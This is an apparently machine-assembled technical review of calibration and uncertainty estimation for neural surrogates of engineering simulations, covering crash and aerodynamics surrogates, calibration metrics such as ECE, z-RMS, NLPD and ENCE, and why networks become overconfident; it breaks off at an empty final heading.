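# Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Surrogates for Safety-Critical Engineering

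## What a neural surrogate is and which errors it can make

A neural surrogate is a neural network trained to imitate a solver, a slow program that simulates physics. A solver might compute how air flows round a wing, how heat builds up in a reactor core or how a car body folds in a crash, and a single run can occupy a computing cluster for hours. The surrogate learns from finished runs and then approximates the answer for a new case in seconds, which is useful when a designer has thousands of variants to compare and time to simulate only a few.

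A surrogate returns an answer for any input in the right format, whether or not its training runs covered anything similar. According to NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to the company's software for building surrogates, a network trained on one style of car body will produce a believable pressure field for a different style, but with a much larger error and no outward sign of it. Engineers in safety-critical work therefore want an uncertainty estimate that matches the size of the surrogate's errors, a property called calibration. They also want a detector for inputs that are out of distribution (OOD), meaning unlike those in the training data. Neither means much until they have decided whether the solver's output or the physical event counts as the right answer.

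### What a solver computes

A solver starts from equations that nobody can solve exactly for a real shape. For a crash, the governing equation is Newton's second law applied to a deforming body. Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CARCRASHNET*, a public collection of crash simulations, use this form of it:

mass × acceleration + internal force + contact force = external force

The internal force is the metal's resistance to bending and stretching. The contact force arises wherever parts press on each other or on the wall. To make the equation computable, the solver divides the body into a mesh of small cells and calculates the motion of every cell corner, called a node. It also needs boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges of the simulated region. In *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) simulated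 air flowing past a standard wing section. Their base mesh had 240,000 cells, and their boundary conditions fixed the incoming air speed at 52 metres per second, the air speed at the wing's surface at zero, and the pressure where the air leaves.

The running time depends on the number of cells multiplied by the number of steps. A typical crash solver uses time steps shorter than the time a stress wave needs to cross the smallest cell. Stress waves travel through steel at about five kilometres per second, so a five-millimetre cell limits each step to roughly one microsecond, and simulating 70 milliseconds of a crash takes about 70,000 steps. At each step, the solver updates the whole mesh and checks for new contacts between parts. According to the French AI company Mistral, one full-vehicle run takes hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores, and up to 24 hours for the most detailed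 models.

An engineer usually needs a few numbers from all this. A quantity of interest is a number that an engineering decision depends on, such as the drag of a wing, the peak temperature of a component or the peak force of a car against a wall.

### How engineers build a surrogate

*Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure for a car that strikes a pole sideways at 33 km/h. The work comes mostly from the carmaker SEAT.

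1. Sample the design variables. The team chose eight, among them the position of the pole, the thickness of the sill under the doors and the sill's shape, and gave each a range. They then picked 200 combinations by Latin hypercube sampling. This method cuts each variable's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once, so that even a small set of runs covers each range evenly.
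2. Run the solver on every combination.
3. Train the network. The team used 150 of the runs to adjust the network's weights until the predicted positions of about 280,000 nodes came as close as possible to the solver's. They used 25 more to decide when to stop and kept the last 25 for the test.
4. Query the network with a new design.

The 25 test designs came from the same ranges as the training designs, so the test measures the error only within those ranges. The thickness of the outer sill, for instance, ran from 1.2 to 1.8 mm. If an engineer enters 2.5 mm, the surrogate will still predict a deformed shape for the car, but the test did not measure the error of such predictions.

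Several kinds of network can be used for the third step. A feedforward network passes a short list of numbers through successive layers. Kirsch and colleagues trained one that takes the angle of the wing and the Reynolds number, which characterises the flow, and returns the lift and drag coefficients. A neural operator maps a whole input field, such as the permeability of the ground at every point, to a whole solution field, and can work on grids of different resolution. A mesh transformer groups the nodes of a mesh into a smaller number of units, called tokens, and lets every token exchange information with every other, so an impact at the bumper can directly affect the prediction for the cabin. The older mesh graph network passes information only between neighbouring nodes and needs many rounds to carry it across a car.

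### Mistral Crash Dynamics

The largest crash surrogate described publicly so far is Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral, a mesh transformer with 1.5 billion parameters that Mistral announced on 3 December 2026. The company trained it on 40,000 simulated crashes of eight vehicles. Mistral claims that the model predicts the deformation of a whole vehicle in seconds, with "millimeter-scale accuracy", and that it needs far fewer new simulations to adapt to another vehicle than a network trained from scratch.

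*Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the full corpus of 55,049 runs took about 12 million core-hours to compute, or roughly 220 core-hours per run. The runs cover many variants of ten vehicles, eight of which were used in the main training, but every run is a head-on impact with a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h. Crashtral accepts impact speed as an input, although the speed never varied in its training runs.

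Accuracy also depends heavily on the vehicle. Razzaq reports that Crashtral's error was 106.2 mm on a pickup absent from its training data, and that it fell to 16.9 mm after the company trained the model further on 100 simulations of that pickup. Razzaq lists displacement, stress and permanent strain as the model's outputs, but no error estimate.

Mistral expects engineers to use the model to narrow down designs before running long simulations and building physical prototypes, according to *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering* (Dotson, 2026). The company calls physical tests the final reference in its announcement and does not present the model as a substitute for crash tests.

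### Three gaps between a prediction and a decision

"Millimeter-scale accuracy" here refers to the difference between the surrogate's prediction and the solver's result, not the difference from a real car or the error in the number an engineer will act on.

Nearly all published accuracy figures measure **surrogate-to-solver error**, because it is easy to measure by running the solver on designs held back from training and comparing the results. This error varies a good deal with the vehicle and the amount of data. The crash network of Elrefaie and colleagues had a root-mean-square position error of 21.8 mm on a Toyota Yaris, for which the team had 500 simulations, and 61.5 mm on a Chevrolet Silverado, a more complex vehicle for which it had only 75. More simulations or a better network can usually reduce this error.

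A solver's results can differ from reality because its mesh is too coarse, its inputs are inaccurate, or its equations simplify the physics. Elrefaie and colleagues compared their solver with a published physical crash test. Their solver overpredicted the peak force on the wall by about 14.6% and underpredicted the duration of that force by about 19.6%. A second, commercial solver differed from theirs by 7.2% on peak force. A surrogate trained on such runs reproduces their errors.

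The wing study by Kirsch and colleagues measures both the surrogate's error against its solver and its error against experiment. Their network matched the solver closely, with typical errors of about 0.0006 in the lift coefficient and 0.0002 in the drag coefficient. Against wind-tunnel measurements, the relative error was far larger, though below 20% over most of the range. It closely followed the solver's own error, so most of it came from the simulations used to train the network. The uncertainty band around the surrogate's predictions missed much of the experimental data. It left out uncertainty in the solver's inputs, which would have widened it.

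An invented example shows why good calibration against the solver does not protect against the solver's own error. Suppose a car's true peak wall force is 500 kN and the solver overpredicts it by 14.6%, giving 573 kN. The surrogate reproduces the solver with no bias and a standard deviation of 10 kN, and it reports that uncertainty correctly. Its 95% interval is then the prediction plus or minus 19.6 kN, or about 553 to 593 kN if the prediction equals the solver's value. Over many such cases, the intervals contain the solver's value 95% of the time, as they should, but almost never contain the true force. An interval would include 500 kN only if the surrogate's prediction were more than 53 kN below the solver's value, which happens less than once in ten million cases. Further training would, if anything, make matters worse, because cutting the standard deviation to 5 kN would halve the interval's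 width and leave it centred on 573 kN.

Only measurements can reveal this bias, because held-out solver runs contain it too. This matters in the car industry because, as Elrefaie and colleagues note, BMW has reported an approval procedure in which officially recognised simulations can replace selected physical crash tests.

**Field prediction to quantity of interest.** A surrogate may predict the displacement of 280,000 nodes while the decision depends on the distance between two of them. Curtosi and colleagues tested this with the "survival space", the distance from the pillar between the doors to the ridge in the middle of the cabin floor. Their table compares four of the eight networks they tried as follows (a positive survival-space error means that the surrogate shows more room for the occupant than the solver does, which is the dangerous direction):

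| Network | Average field error (mm) | Mean survival-space error (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshGeoFLARE | 3.20 | −4.2 | 10.1 |
| GeoTransolver | 4.12 | −0.9 | 10.3 |
| MeshTransolver | 13.60 | +46.0 | 15.2 |
| MeshGraphNet | 16.23 | −5.6 | 50.5 |

MeshGeoFLARE had the smallest field error of the eight networks, but GeoTransolver had less bias in the survival space. MeshTransolver had a smaller field error than MeshGraphNet, yet it overestimated the solver's survival space by 46 mm on average. For the best network, the survival-space errors scattered by about 10 mm, three times its average field error. With 25 test cases, the small differences in this table are not very reliable, but the 46 mm error is too large for that caveat to apply.

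Uncertainty estimates also become less reliable when a predicted field is reduced to a single number. Drag, for example, is a sum of forces over the surface of a body. If the errors at 10,000 equally weighted surface points were independent, most of them would cancel, and their average would be about a hundred times smaller than the error at one point. If the errors all had the same sign, none would cancel. NVIDIA notes that the uncertainty in a surrogate's field is correlated from point to point, so the width of a drag interval that assumes independence is only a lower bound on the correct width.

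### Kinds of uncertainty

Machine-learning texts usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, which remains however much data one collects. For example, two cars from the same production line will not crumple identically against the same wall. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more training simulations could reduce it.

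For surrogates, the data contribute almost no aleatoric uncertainty. A typical solver for steady airflow gives the same field every time it runs on the same shape. In *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the noise as negligible and epistemic uncertainty as dominant. NVIDIA lists exceptions that carry real scatter: experimental measurements, solvers that use random numbers, and simulations averaged over a limited stretch of time.

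This statement is about the training data, not about cars or wings themselves. In the full-vehicle runs of Elrefaie and colleagues, the material properties stay fixed within each campaign. Real steel varies from batch to batch, but a surrogate trained on those runs has no data on that variation, and its stated uncertainty does not account for it.

Many networks nevertheless have an output designed for aleatoric noise, and on deterministic data that output still comes out above zero. What it picks up is residual variance: a learned estimate of the error that remains because the surrogate does not reproduce every feature of the solver's output. A network that smooths over sharp folds in sheet metal will be wrong near folds again and again, and training can teach it to state a larger variance there. The two parts add up:

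total variance = epistemic variance + residual variance

An interval meant to contain the solver's value must reflect the total predictive uncertainty. The epistemic part helps identify where further simulations would be useful. Neither includes the solver's own bias.

### The equation residual

One can also check the surrogate's prediction without another solver run by substituting it into the governing equations and seeing whether they balance. For the crash equation above, this means computing both sides from the predicted motion and subtracting one from the other. The difference is the equation residual, which is zero everywhere for an exact solution.

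A large residual is a good reason to distrust a prediction, but a small one is much weaker evidence that the prediction is right. For example, a metal rod might have its ends held at 20 and 100 degrees. Once the heat flow is steady, the governing equation requires only that the temperature change along the rod in a straight line. A surrogate that predicts a straight line from 20 to 60 degrees has a residual of zero, but it has the boundary condition wrong and is 40 degrees too low at the hot end. NVIDIA adds that training data often have residuals of their own, because a solver balances its equations only approximately, and this makes the residual a less reliable sign of error. The check also can't find an error in the equations themselves, so a prediction can satisfy a crude turbulence model and still misrepresent the real flow.

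The word "residual" has other uses in this literature. Song and colleagues, for instance, use "residual field" for the difference between the surrogate's prediction and the solver's output. Computing that difference requires the solver's output, which a surrogate's user does not have.

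## Calibration: whether stated uncertainty matches actual error

A surrogate's developers have the solver's output for the runs they held back from training, so they can check the stated uncertainty as well as the prediction, but they can learn little from a single run. Suppose a surrogate predicts a wing's drag coefficient as 0.030 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the solver gives 0.032. The surrogate may be overconfident, or this may be one of the roughly 5% of cases where the error is at least two standard deviations even though the stated uncertainty is correct. Calibration is therefore a property of many predictions together, and much of the difficulty is deciding which predictions to pool.

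### Confidence in a category

The idea is simplest for a classifier, a network that chooses between categories and attaches a confidence to its choice. An engineer might train one to predict whether a part will exceed its temperature limit. Of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as:

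P(prediction is correct, given that confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Confidence varies continuously, so few predictions in a test set share the same value. The usual solution is to sort them into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. A reliability diagram plots that share against confidence. The points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident one lie below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may reflect only a few cases.

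The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each gap by the size of its bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 800 predictions with a confidence of 0.9, of which 88% are right, and 200 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 40% are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056. Guo and colleagues used the ECE to show that the accurate image classifiers of their day were overconfident. They suggest that high-risk applications may also need the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin (0.20 in the example).

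Calibration is useful because it lets people act directly on a stated probability. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates this with a rain forecast. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a wet day has a loss of 0.9, the best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. When the forecast is calibrated, no other rule based on the forecast alone has a lower expected loss, even if a more informative forecast exists. When it is miscalibrated, it might rain on 20% of the days given a 5% forecast, and people following the rule would go without an umbrella when they should carry one.

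### Confidence in a number

Most surrogates predict quantities such as pressure or displacement, and their predictions are almost never exactly right. A calibration check must therefore use the surrogate's full predicted distribution, which is often a normal distribution centred on the prediction with a stated standard deviation σ.

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, define calibration through quantiles. The 90% quantile of a stated distribution is the value below which the distribution puts 90% of the probability. Over many cases, 90% of the true values should fall below their respective 90% quantiles, and the same should hold at every other level:

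share of cases with true value ≤ stated p-quantile → p, for every p from 0 to 1

To test calibration, Kuleshov and colleagues choose a set of levels p_j, measure the share of true values that fall below the model's predicted quantile at each level, and plot the observed shares against the stated levels. Their calibration error is the sum of w_j × (p_j − observed share_j)², where the weights w_j can all equal 1. If only 80 of 100 true values fall below their stated 95% quantiles, the model's 95% quantiles are actually 80% quantiles.

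*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) uses several simpler measures for surrogates. Let e_i be the solver's value minus the prediction in case i, σ_i the stated standard deviation, and N the number of cases.

**Coverage** is the share of true values inside their stated intervals. For a 95% interval from a normal distribution, the formula is:

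coverage = (number of cases with |e_i| ≤ 1.96 σ_i) / N

The target coverage is 0.95. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for optical pulse sensors, calls this measure by its common name, prediction interval coverage probability (PICP). When coverage is calculated over points on a surface, 95% means that the intervals contain 95% of the point values, not that the whole field lies within its band for 95% of cars.

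**z-RMS** compares the size of the errors with the stated standard deviations:

z-RMS = √[(1/N) × Σ (e_i / σ_i)²]

The target z-RMS is 1, and a value of 2 means that errors are typically twice as large as stated. Because the formula squares each ratio of error to stated uncertainty, a few extreme misses can dominate the result. If 99 cases out of 100 have an average squared ratio of 1 and the last misses by ten stated standard deviations, z-RMS rises to 1.41, while coverage drops by only about one percentage point. Coverage alone is therefore not enough for engineers concerned about rare large errors.

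**Negative log predictive density (NLPD)** scores the prediction and its uncertainty together:

NLPD = (1/N) × Σ [½ ln(2πσ_i²) + e_i² / (2σ_i²)]

A lower score is better. The first term penalises wide distributions, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to σ, so a surrogate can't improve its score just by stating very large uncertainty. The score depends on the units of measurement, so it is only useful for comparing models that predict the same quantity.

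**Sharpness** measures how narrow the stated distributions are. Tangsali and colleagues use the average standard deviation:

sharpness = (1/N) × Σ σ_i

Kuleshov and colleagues average the variance instead. Under either definition, a smaller value means a sharper forecast, which is an advantage only if the forecast remains calibrated and accurate.

### Rescaling by one factor

In five invented cases, a surrogate's predicted standard deviation is 1 and its errors are 2, −1, 3, 0 and −2. The squared errors add up to 18, so z-RMS is √(18/5) = 1.90. Only the errors of −1 and 0 lie within ±1.96, so the nominal 95% interval covers 40% of the cases.

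The common repair is to multiply every standard deviation by the z-RMS, which leaves the predictions unchanged. All five standard deviations become 1.90, and the z-RMS becomes 1. The intervals reach 3.72 either side of the prediction, so they cover all five cases, though with only five cases, coverage can only move in steps of 20 points. The NLPD drops from 2.72 to 2.06, the lowest value that any single scaling factor can give.

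Developers fit the factor on one set of solver runs and test it on another, because fitting makes z-RMS equal 1 on the first set. When Tangsali and colleagues did this for car aerodynamics, z-RMS was within 0.01 of the target on new cars of the same body style.

The factor is the same for every case, so it can't change which case has the largest stated uncertainty. The table shows three surrogates that make the same five errors but distribute their uncertainty differently. Each has its own factor, so all three have a z-RMS of exactly 1 and a coverage of 100%. The last column is the Spearman rank correlation between error size and stated uncertainty, which is 1 if the cases fall in the same order on both measures and −1 if the orders are opposite.

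| Original standard deviations for errors 2, −1, 3, 0, −2 | Factor | Sharpness after rescaling | NLPD after rescaling | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 2.06 | undefined (all tied) |
| 1.5, 1, 2, 0.5, 1 | 1.34 | 1.61 | 1.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 1, 2, 1 | 2.43 | 2.91 | 2.39 | −0.76 |

An engineer with time for one solver run would want to check the case with the error of 3. For the surrogate in the second row, the largest uncertainty is on that case, but for the one in the third row it is on the case with no error, both before and after rescaling.

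Kuleshov and colleagues propose a more flexible repair that learns a curve from stated to observed probabilities and uses it to relabel every quantile. On one of their eight datasets, it cut a Bayesian neural network's calibration error from 0.205 to 0.017, though for linear regression the error rose slightly on two of the eight. The curve can correct the shape of the distribution as well as its width. But the same curve applies to every case, so if the stated distributions are normal, the repair does not change which cases have wider intervals than others.

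### Accuracy, sharpness and error ranking

Accuracy and calibration need separate checks because a more accurate surrogate can be worse calibrated. A surrogate with typical errors of 60 mm and a predicted standard deviation of 60 mm is calibrated. Most engineers would prefer the predictions of a surrogate with typical errors of 5 mm, even if its predicted standard deviation were 1 mm and it were therefore not calibrated.

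A calibrated model can also be almost uninformative. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass the quantile test by ignoring the input and stating the overall distribution of outcomes every time. More realistically, a surrogate might make decent predictions but attach the same wide interval to all of them, with the width chosen so that 95% of the true values fall inside. The interval then gives a fair idea of the typical error, which may be all a designer needs for a first comparison of variants, but it doesn't help the designer choose which variant to send back to the solver.

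Some calibration scores don't detect this problem at all. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) reports that the average gap between stated and observed coverage can be zero even when the stated distributions are statistically independent of the true ones. Sharpness doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is an average over all cases. The rank correlation directly tests whether larger uncertainties go with larger errors, but it ignores the size of the uncertainty, so multiplying every σ by 100 leaves it unchanged. Tangsali and colleagues therefore report calibration and error ranking separately, and found that the best method for one was not always the best for the other.

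### Average and conditional calibration

All the measures so far pool the whole test set, so excess caution in one place can cancel overconfidence in another. For example, the flow over most of a fast aircraft wing is smooth and easy for a surrogate to predict. But at a shock, a thin front where the pressure jumps, a small mistake in the front's position produces a large pressure error.

Suppose 90% of the surface points lie in smooth flow, where errors are half as large as stated, and 10% lie near the shock, where they are 2.78 times as large as stated. The overall z-RMS is √(0.9 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 2.78²) = 1.00. If the errors in each region follow a normal distribution, the 95% intervals contain nearly every true value in smooth flow but only 52% of those near the shock. The surrogate passes both tests, with a z-RMS of 1.00 and overall coverage of 95%, even though its intervals are unreliable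 near the shock, where an engineer most needs a warning.

Average calibration means that errors match the stated uncertainty over the whole test set. Conditional calibration requires them to match within each group of cases as well. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) calls conditional calibration "consistency" when cases are grouped by their stated uncertainty and "adaptivity" when they are grouped by input features, such as the region of the wing.

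*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) takes the route of consistency. Among all cases with a stated standard deviation of σ, the mean squared error should be σ². To test this, one sorts the cases by σ, cuts them into M equal bins and computes the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE):

ENCE = (1/M) × Σ |RMV_m − RMSE_m| / RMV_m

RMV_m is the root of the mean stated variance in bin m, and RMSE_m is the root-mean-square error there. If the wing surrogate states a larger σ near the shock, but one that is still too small, the shock points fall in the upper bins and the mismatch shows up in the ENCE. If it states the same σ everywhere, sorting by σ does not separate the shock points from the rest, and the ENCE can be zero. The 2019 paper notes this weakness and recommends a second statistic, the coefficient of variation of the stated standard deviations,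 which is zero when they are all equal.

Grouping by input features would reveal the problem in both versions of the surrogate, but someone has to choose the right feature. Tangsali and colleagues found a similar pattern in crash simulations. After rescaling, one surrogate had a z-RMS of 0.99 over seven test runs. Two of those runs had 3.5 times the error of the others, but their stated uncertainty was no higher.

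Calibration cannot be checked for a single input. A deterministic solver gives one value for each input and the surrogate makes one error there, so there is no frequency to compare with the stated probability. Every claim of conditional calibration therefore applies to particular groups of inputs.

### Criticisms of the expected calibration error

The first objection to the ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Gopalan and Hu give an extreme example with two equally common kinds of input. The event never happens for the first kind, to which a model assigns a probability of 0.499, and always happens for the second, to which it assigns 0.501. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both predictions fall into the middle bin, where the average prediction and the average outcome are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0. With an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates the predictions and the ECE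 is about 0.5.

These jumps in ECE seem to matter less in real networks. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) compared the binned ECE with a version that removes the jumps by adding random noise to the network's output. The two were nearly identical on three standard image collections, and varying the number of bins from 1 to 100 made little difference. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found the same ranking of calibration methods with 20 bins as with 50. The number of bins matters more when a model uses only a few confidence values. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the language model GPT-5.2 mostly gave round confidence values such as 95 or 100, and its ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins.

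Small test sets can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose such a classifier makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8. By chance, the share of correct ones will typically differ from 80% by about three percentage points. The ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance differences don't cancel, and the score comes out above zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and can lead developers to choose the wrong repair. It recommends bins with equal numbers of cases, which gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width.

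Calibration error can also be estimated without bins. *V-ECE* (2026) trains a second classifier to predict outcomes from the first one's stated probabilities. The estimate of the ordinary ECE is exact as long as the second classifier gets the direction of each miscalibration right, but mistakes in direction bias it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can reliably estimate the squared form of the ECE from a finite sample without some assumption about the data. Gopalan and Hu favour a "smooth" calibration error, which changes only slightly when the predictions change slightly, but they list its extension to regression as unsolved, which limits its use for surrogates.

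The ECE also averages away some errors that matter. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a bin in which half the predictions are 0.35 and half are 0.65, while the correct probability is always 0.5. The average prediction is 0.5, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE, although every prediction is off by 0.15. Narrower bins would separate the two values, but would not help with errors concentrated in a small part of the population, such as Gopalan and Hu's example of patients with a particular medical history. Multicalibration addresses these errors by requiring calibration within each of a large collection of subgroups. It is the classifier's counterpart of testing the wing surrogate separately near the shock, and both depend on the choice of groups.

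Binned scores for regression also need many samples. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) recommends the ENCE over the other scores it compared, but found that calibration scores become consistent only with about 500 to 1,000 samples. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) reports that outliers can distort the ENCE. Surrogate developers often have far fewer than 500 test runs. Curtosi and colleagues, for example, had 25. The many mesh points in each run don't make up for this, because their errors are correlated. With 25 independent values of a quantity of interest, a surrogate whose true coverage is 95% will often have a measured coverage of 88% or 100%.

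### Errors that all cases share

Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, makes a more fundamental objection, which also applies to coverage and quantile calibration. Those tests treat the errors in different cases as independent, but epistemic uncertainty can be shared across cases. In Gopal's example, restated here for a surrogate, each solver value differs from the prediction by a shared offset plus independent scatter with a standard deviation of 1. The developers know only that the offset comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so they correctly state a total standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

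If the offset is 0.5, only 31% of the true values fall below the stated median, however many cases the developers test. The nominal 95% intervals cover 99% of cases at this offset, but would cover only 78% at an offset of 2. The 95% figure is correct on average over the offsets that were possible beforehand, but not for the developers' actual surrogate. A calibration test would therefore show miscalibration even though the developers described their uncertainty correctly.

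Gopal proposes posterior predictive checks instead. The method is to draw a single possible offset, simulate the whole test set with it, compute the calibration error, and repeat this many times. The observed calibration error is a reason for doubt only if it falls outside the simulated range. This is a fairer test of the developers' uncertainty model, and it matters for surrogates because their uncertainty is mostly epistemic. Still, an engineer uses one particular surrogate. If its intervals cover 78% of held-out solver runs, they are too narrow for that engineer, whether or not the shortfall is due to chance.

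## Where a network's uncertainty estimate comes from and why it is often too small

A surrogate trained only to match a solver returns a prediction without a standard deviation. Developers who want one must add an extra output, some randomness, more networks or a different final layer. Each of these methods measures a proxy for the error, such as how much five networks disagree. The stated uncertainty is too small when much of the error comes from a source that the chosen method does not capture.

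The table lists six common sources of uncertainty estimates. The counts for dropout, ensembles and the Gaussian-process layer come from Tangsali and colleagues' work on car aerodynamics.

| Source | What it measures | Networks to train | Evaluations per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Gaps between the scores of competing categories | 1 | 1 |
| Learned variance output | Typical squared error on similar training cases | 1 | 1 |
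| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread when random parts of the network are off | 1 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement between separately trained networks | 5 | 5 |
| Laplace approximation | Spread over weights close to the trained ones | 1, plus a curvature calculation | 1, plus derivatives |
| Gaussian-process layer | Distance from training data in the network's internal features | 1 | 1 |

### Softmax confidence

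A classifier computes a score f for each category, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in category k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r)

The confidence comes free with the prediction. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the log loss, which is −ln(confidence in the correct category), averaged over the training cases. The usual case for expecting overconfidence starts from this loss:

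1. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 on a correct case cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010.
2. Large networks with few restrictions on their weights can reach this point and continue past it.
3. The same networks still make mistakes on new cases, and their accuracy there does not keep pace with their confidence.
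4. Their confidence on new cases therefore exceeds their accuracy.

The arithmetic of the loss is indisputable. Whether the rest of the argument holds for real networks is an empirical question, and the answer has changed over the years.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that calibration error on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, grew as they made networks deeper or wider. It shrank as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In one 110-layer network, the log loss on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the predicted probabilities got worse even as classification improved. They linked the miscalibration to model capacity and weak regularisation but said they could not claim causality.

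*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several of the newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Larger networks within a family still tended to be slightly worse calibrated, but neither size nor the amount of pretraining could explain the differences between families. After recalibration, one network's calibration error was 0.0185 whether it had been pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture mattered most.

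Small models can also be overconfident. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied logistic regression, which has one weight per input variable. They generated the data from a logistic model, so the classifier had the right form, and assumed far more cases than weights. The classifier was still overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of cases. This happens because noise in the data tilts the fitted weights away from the true ones and tends to make them larger, which pushes the predicted probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no penalty on the weights. Overconfidence isn't inevitable, since Bai and colleagues also constructed a different classifier that is underconfident over part of its range.

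Training practice may be a large part of the explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that all the base language models it tested were calibrated when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. It attributes this to language-model developers stopping training before the loss on held-out data starts to rise, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue because the error rate is still falling. This fits the late rise in loss that Guo and colleagues observed.

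Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer families of image classifiers were underconfident rather than overconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, which is evidence against any general ranking of architectures.

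A classifier's size is a poor guide to whether it will be overconfident on familiar inputs. Distribution shift has a more consistent effect. Hekler and colleagues found that confidence generally rose relative to accuracy as images departed further from the training data, in both old and new network families. Recalibrating on familiar images with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant fitted on held-out cases, did not reliably prevent this. Under the two most severe levels of image corruption, it made calibration worse for one of the newer networks.

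### ReLU networks far from the training data

For inputs extremely far from the training data, there is a proof. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, considered networks made of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. If one takes almost any input x and multiplies it by an ever larger number α, the network's confidence in some category k approaches certainty:

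exp(f_k(αx)) / Σ exp(f_r(αx)) → 1 as α → ∞

The proof can be sketched in four steps:

1. Each ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions with one such function on each.
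2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. A ray from the origin therefore changes region only a limited number of times and then stays in its last region for good.
3. In that region, the score of category r is α × s_r + c_r, where s_r and c_r are constants. The gap between the highest score and any other grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax turns a gap between scores into a ratio of exponentials, so the confidence in the leading category approaches 100%.

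For example, if two categories have scores that differ by 0.2α, the confidence is 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. Temperature scaling only delays this rise, because it divides the difference by a constant, and the result still grows without limit as α increases.

The theorem requires that no two categories have identical slopes in the same region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. The restriction to unbounded inputs matters more in practice. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, and engineering variables such as sheet thickness have physical limits too.

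The architecture can also prevent a network from becoming arbitrarily confident on inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's intermediate values for each input, keeps the output scores bounded. Transformers normally include it. Batch normalisation does not bound the scores, because it uses statistics from the training set and an unfamiliar input can still produce very large values. Bounded scores keep the confidence below 100%, but it may still be far too high.

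### What happens to a predicted number

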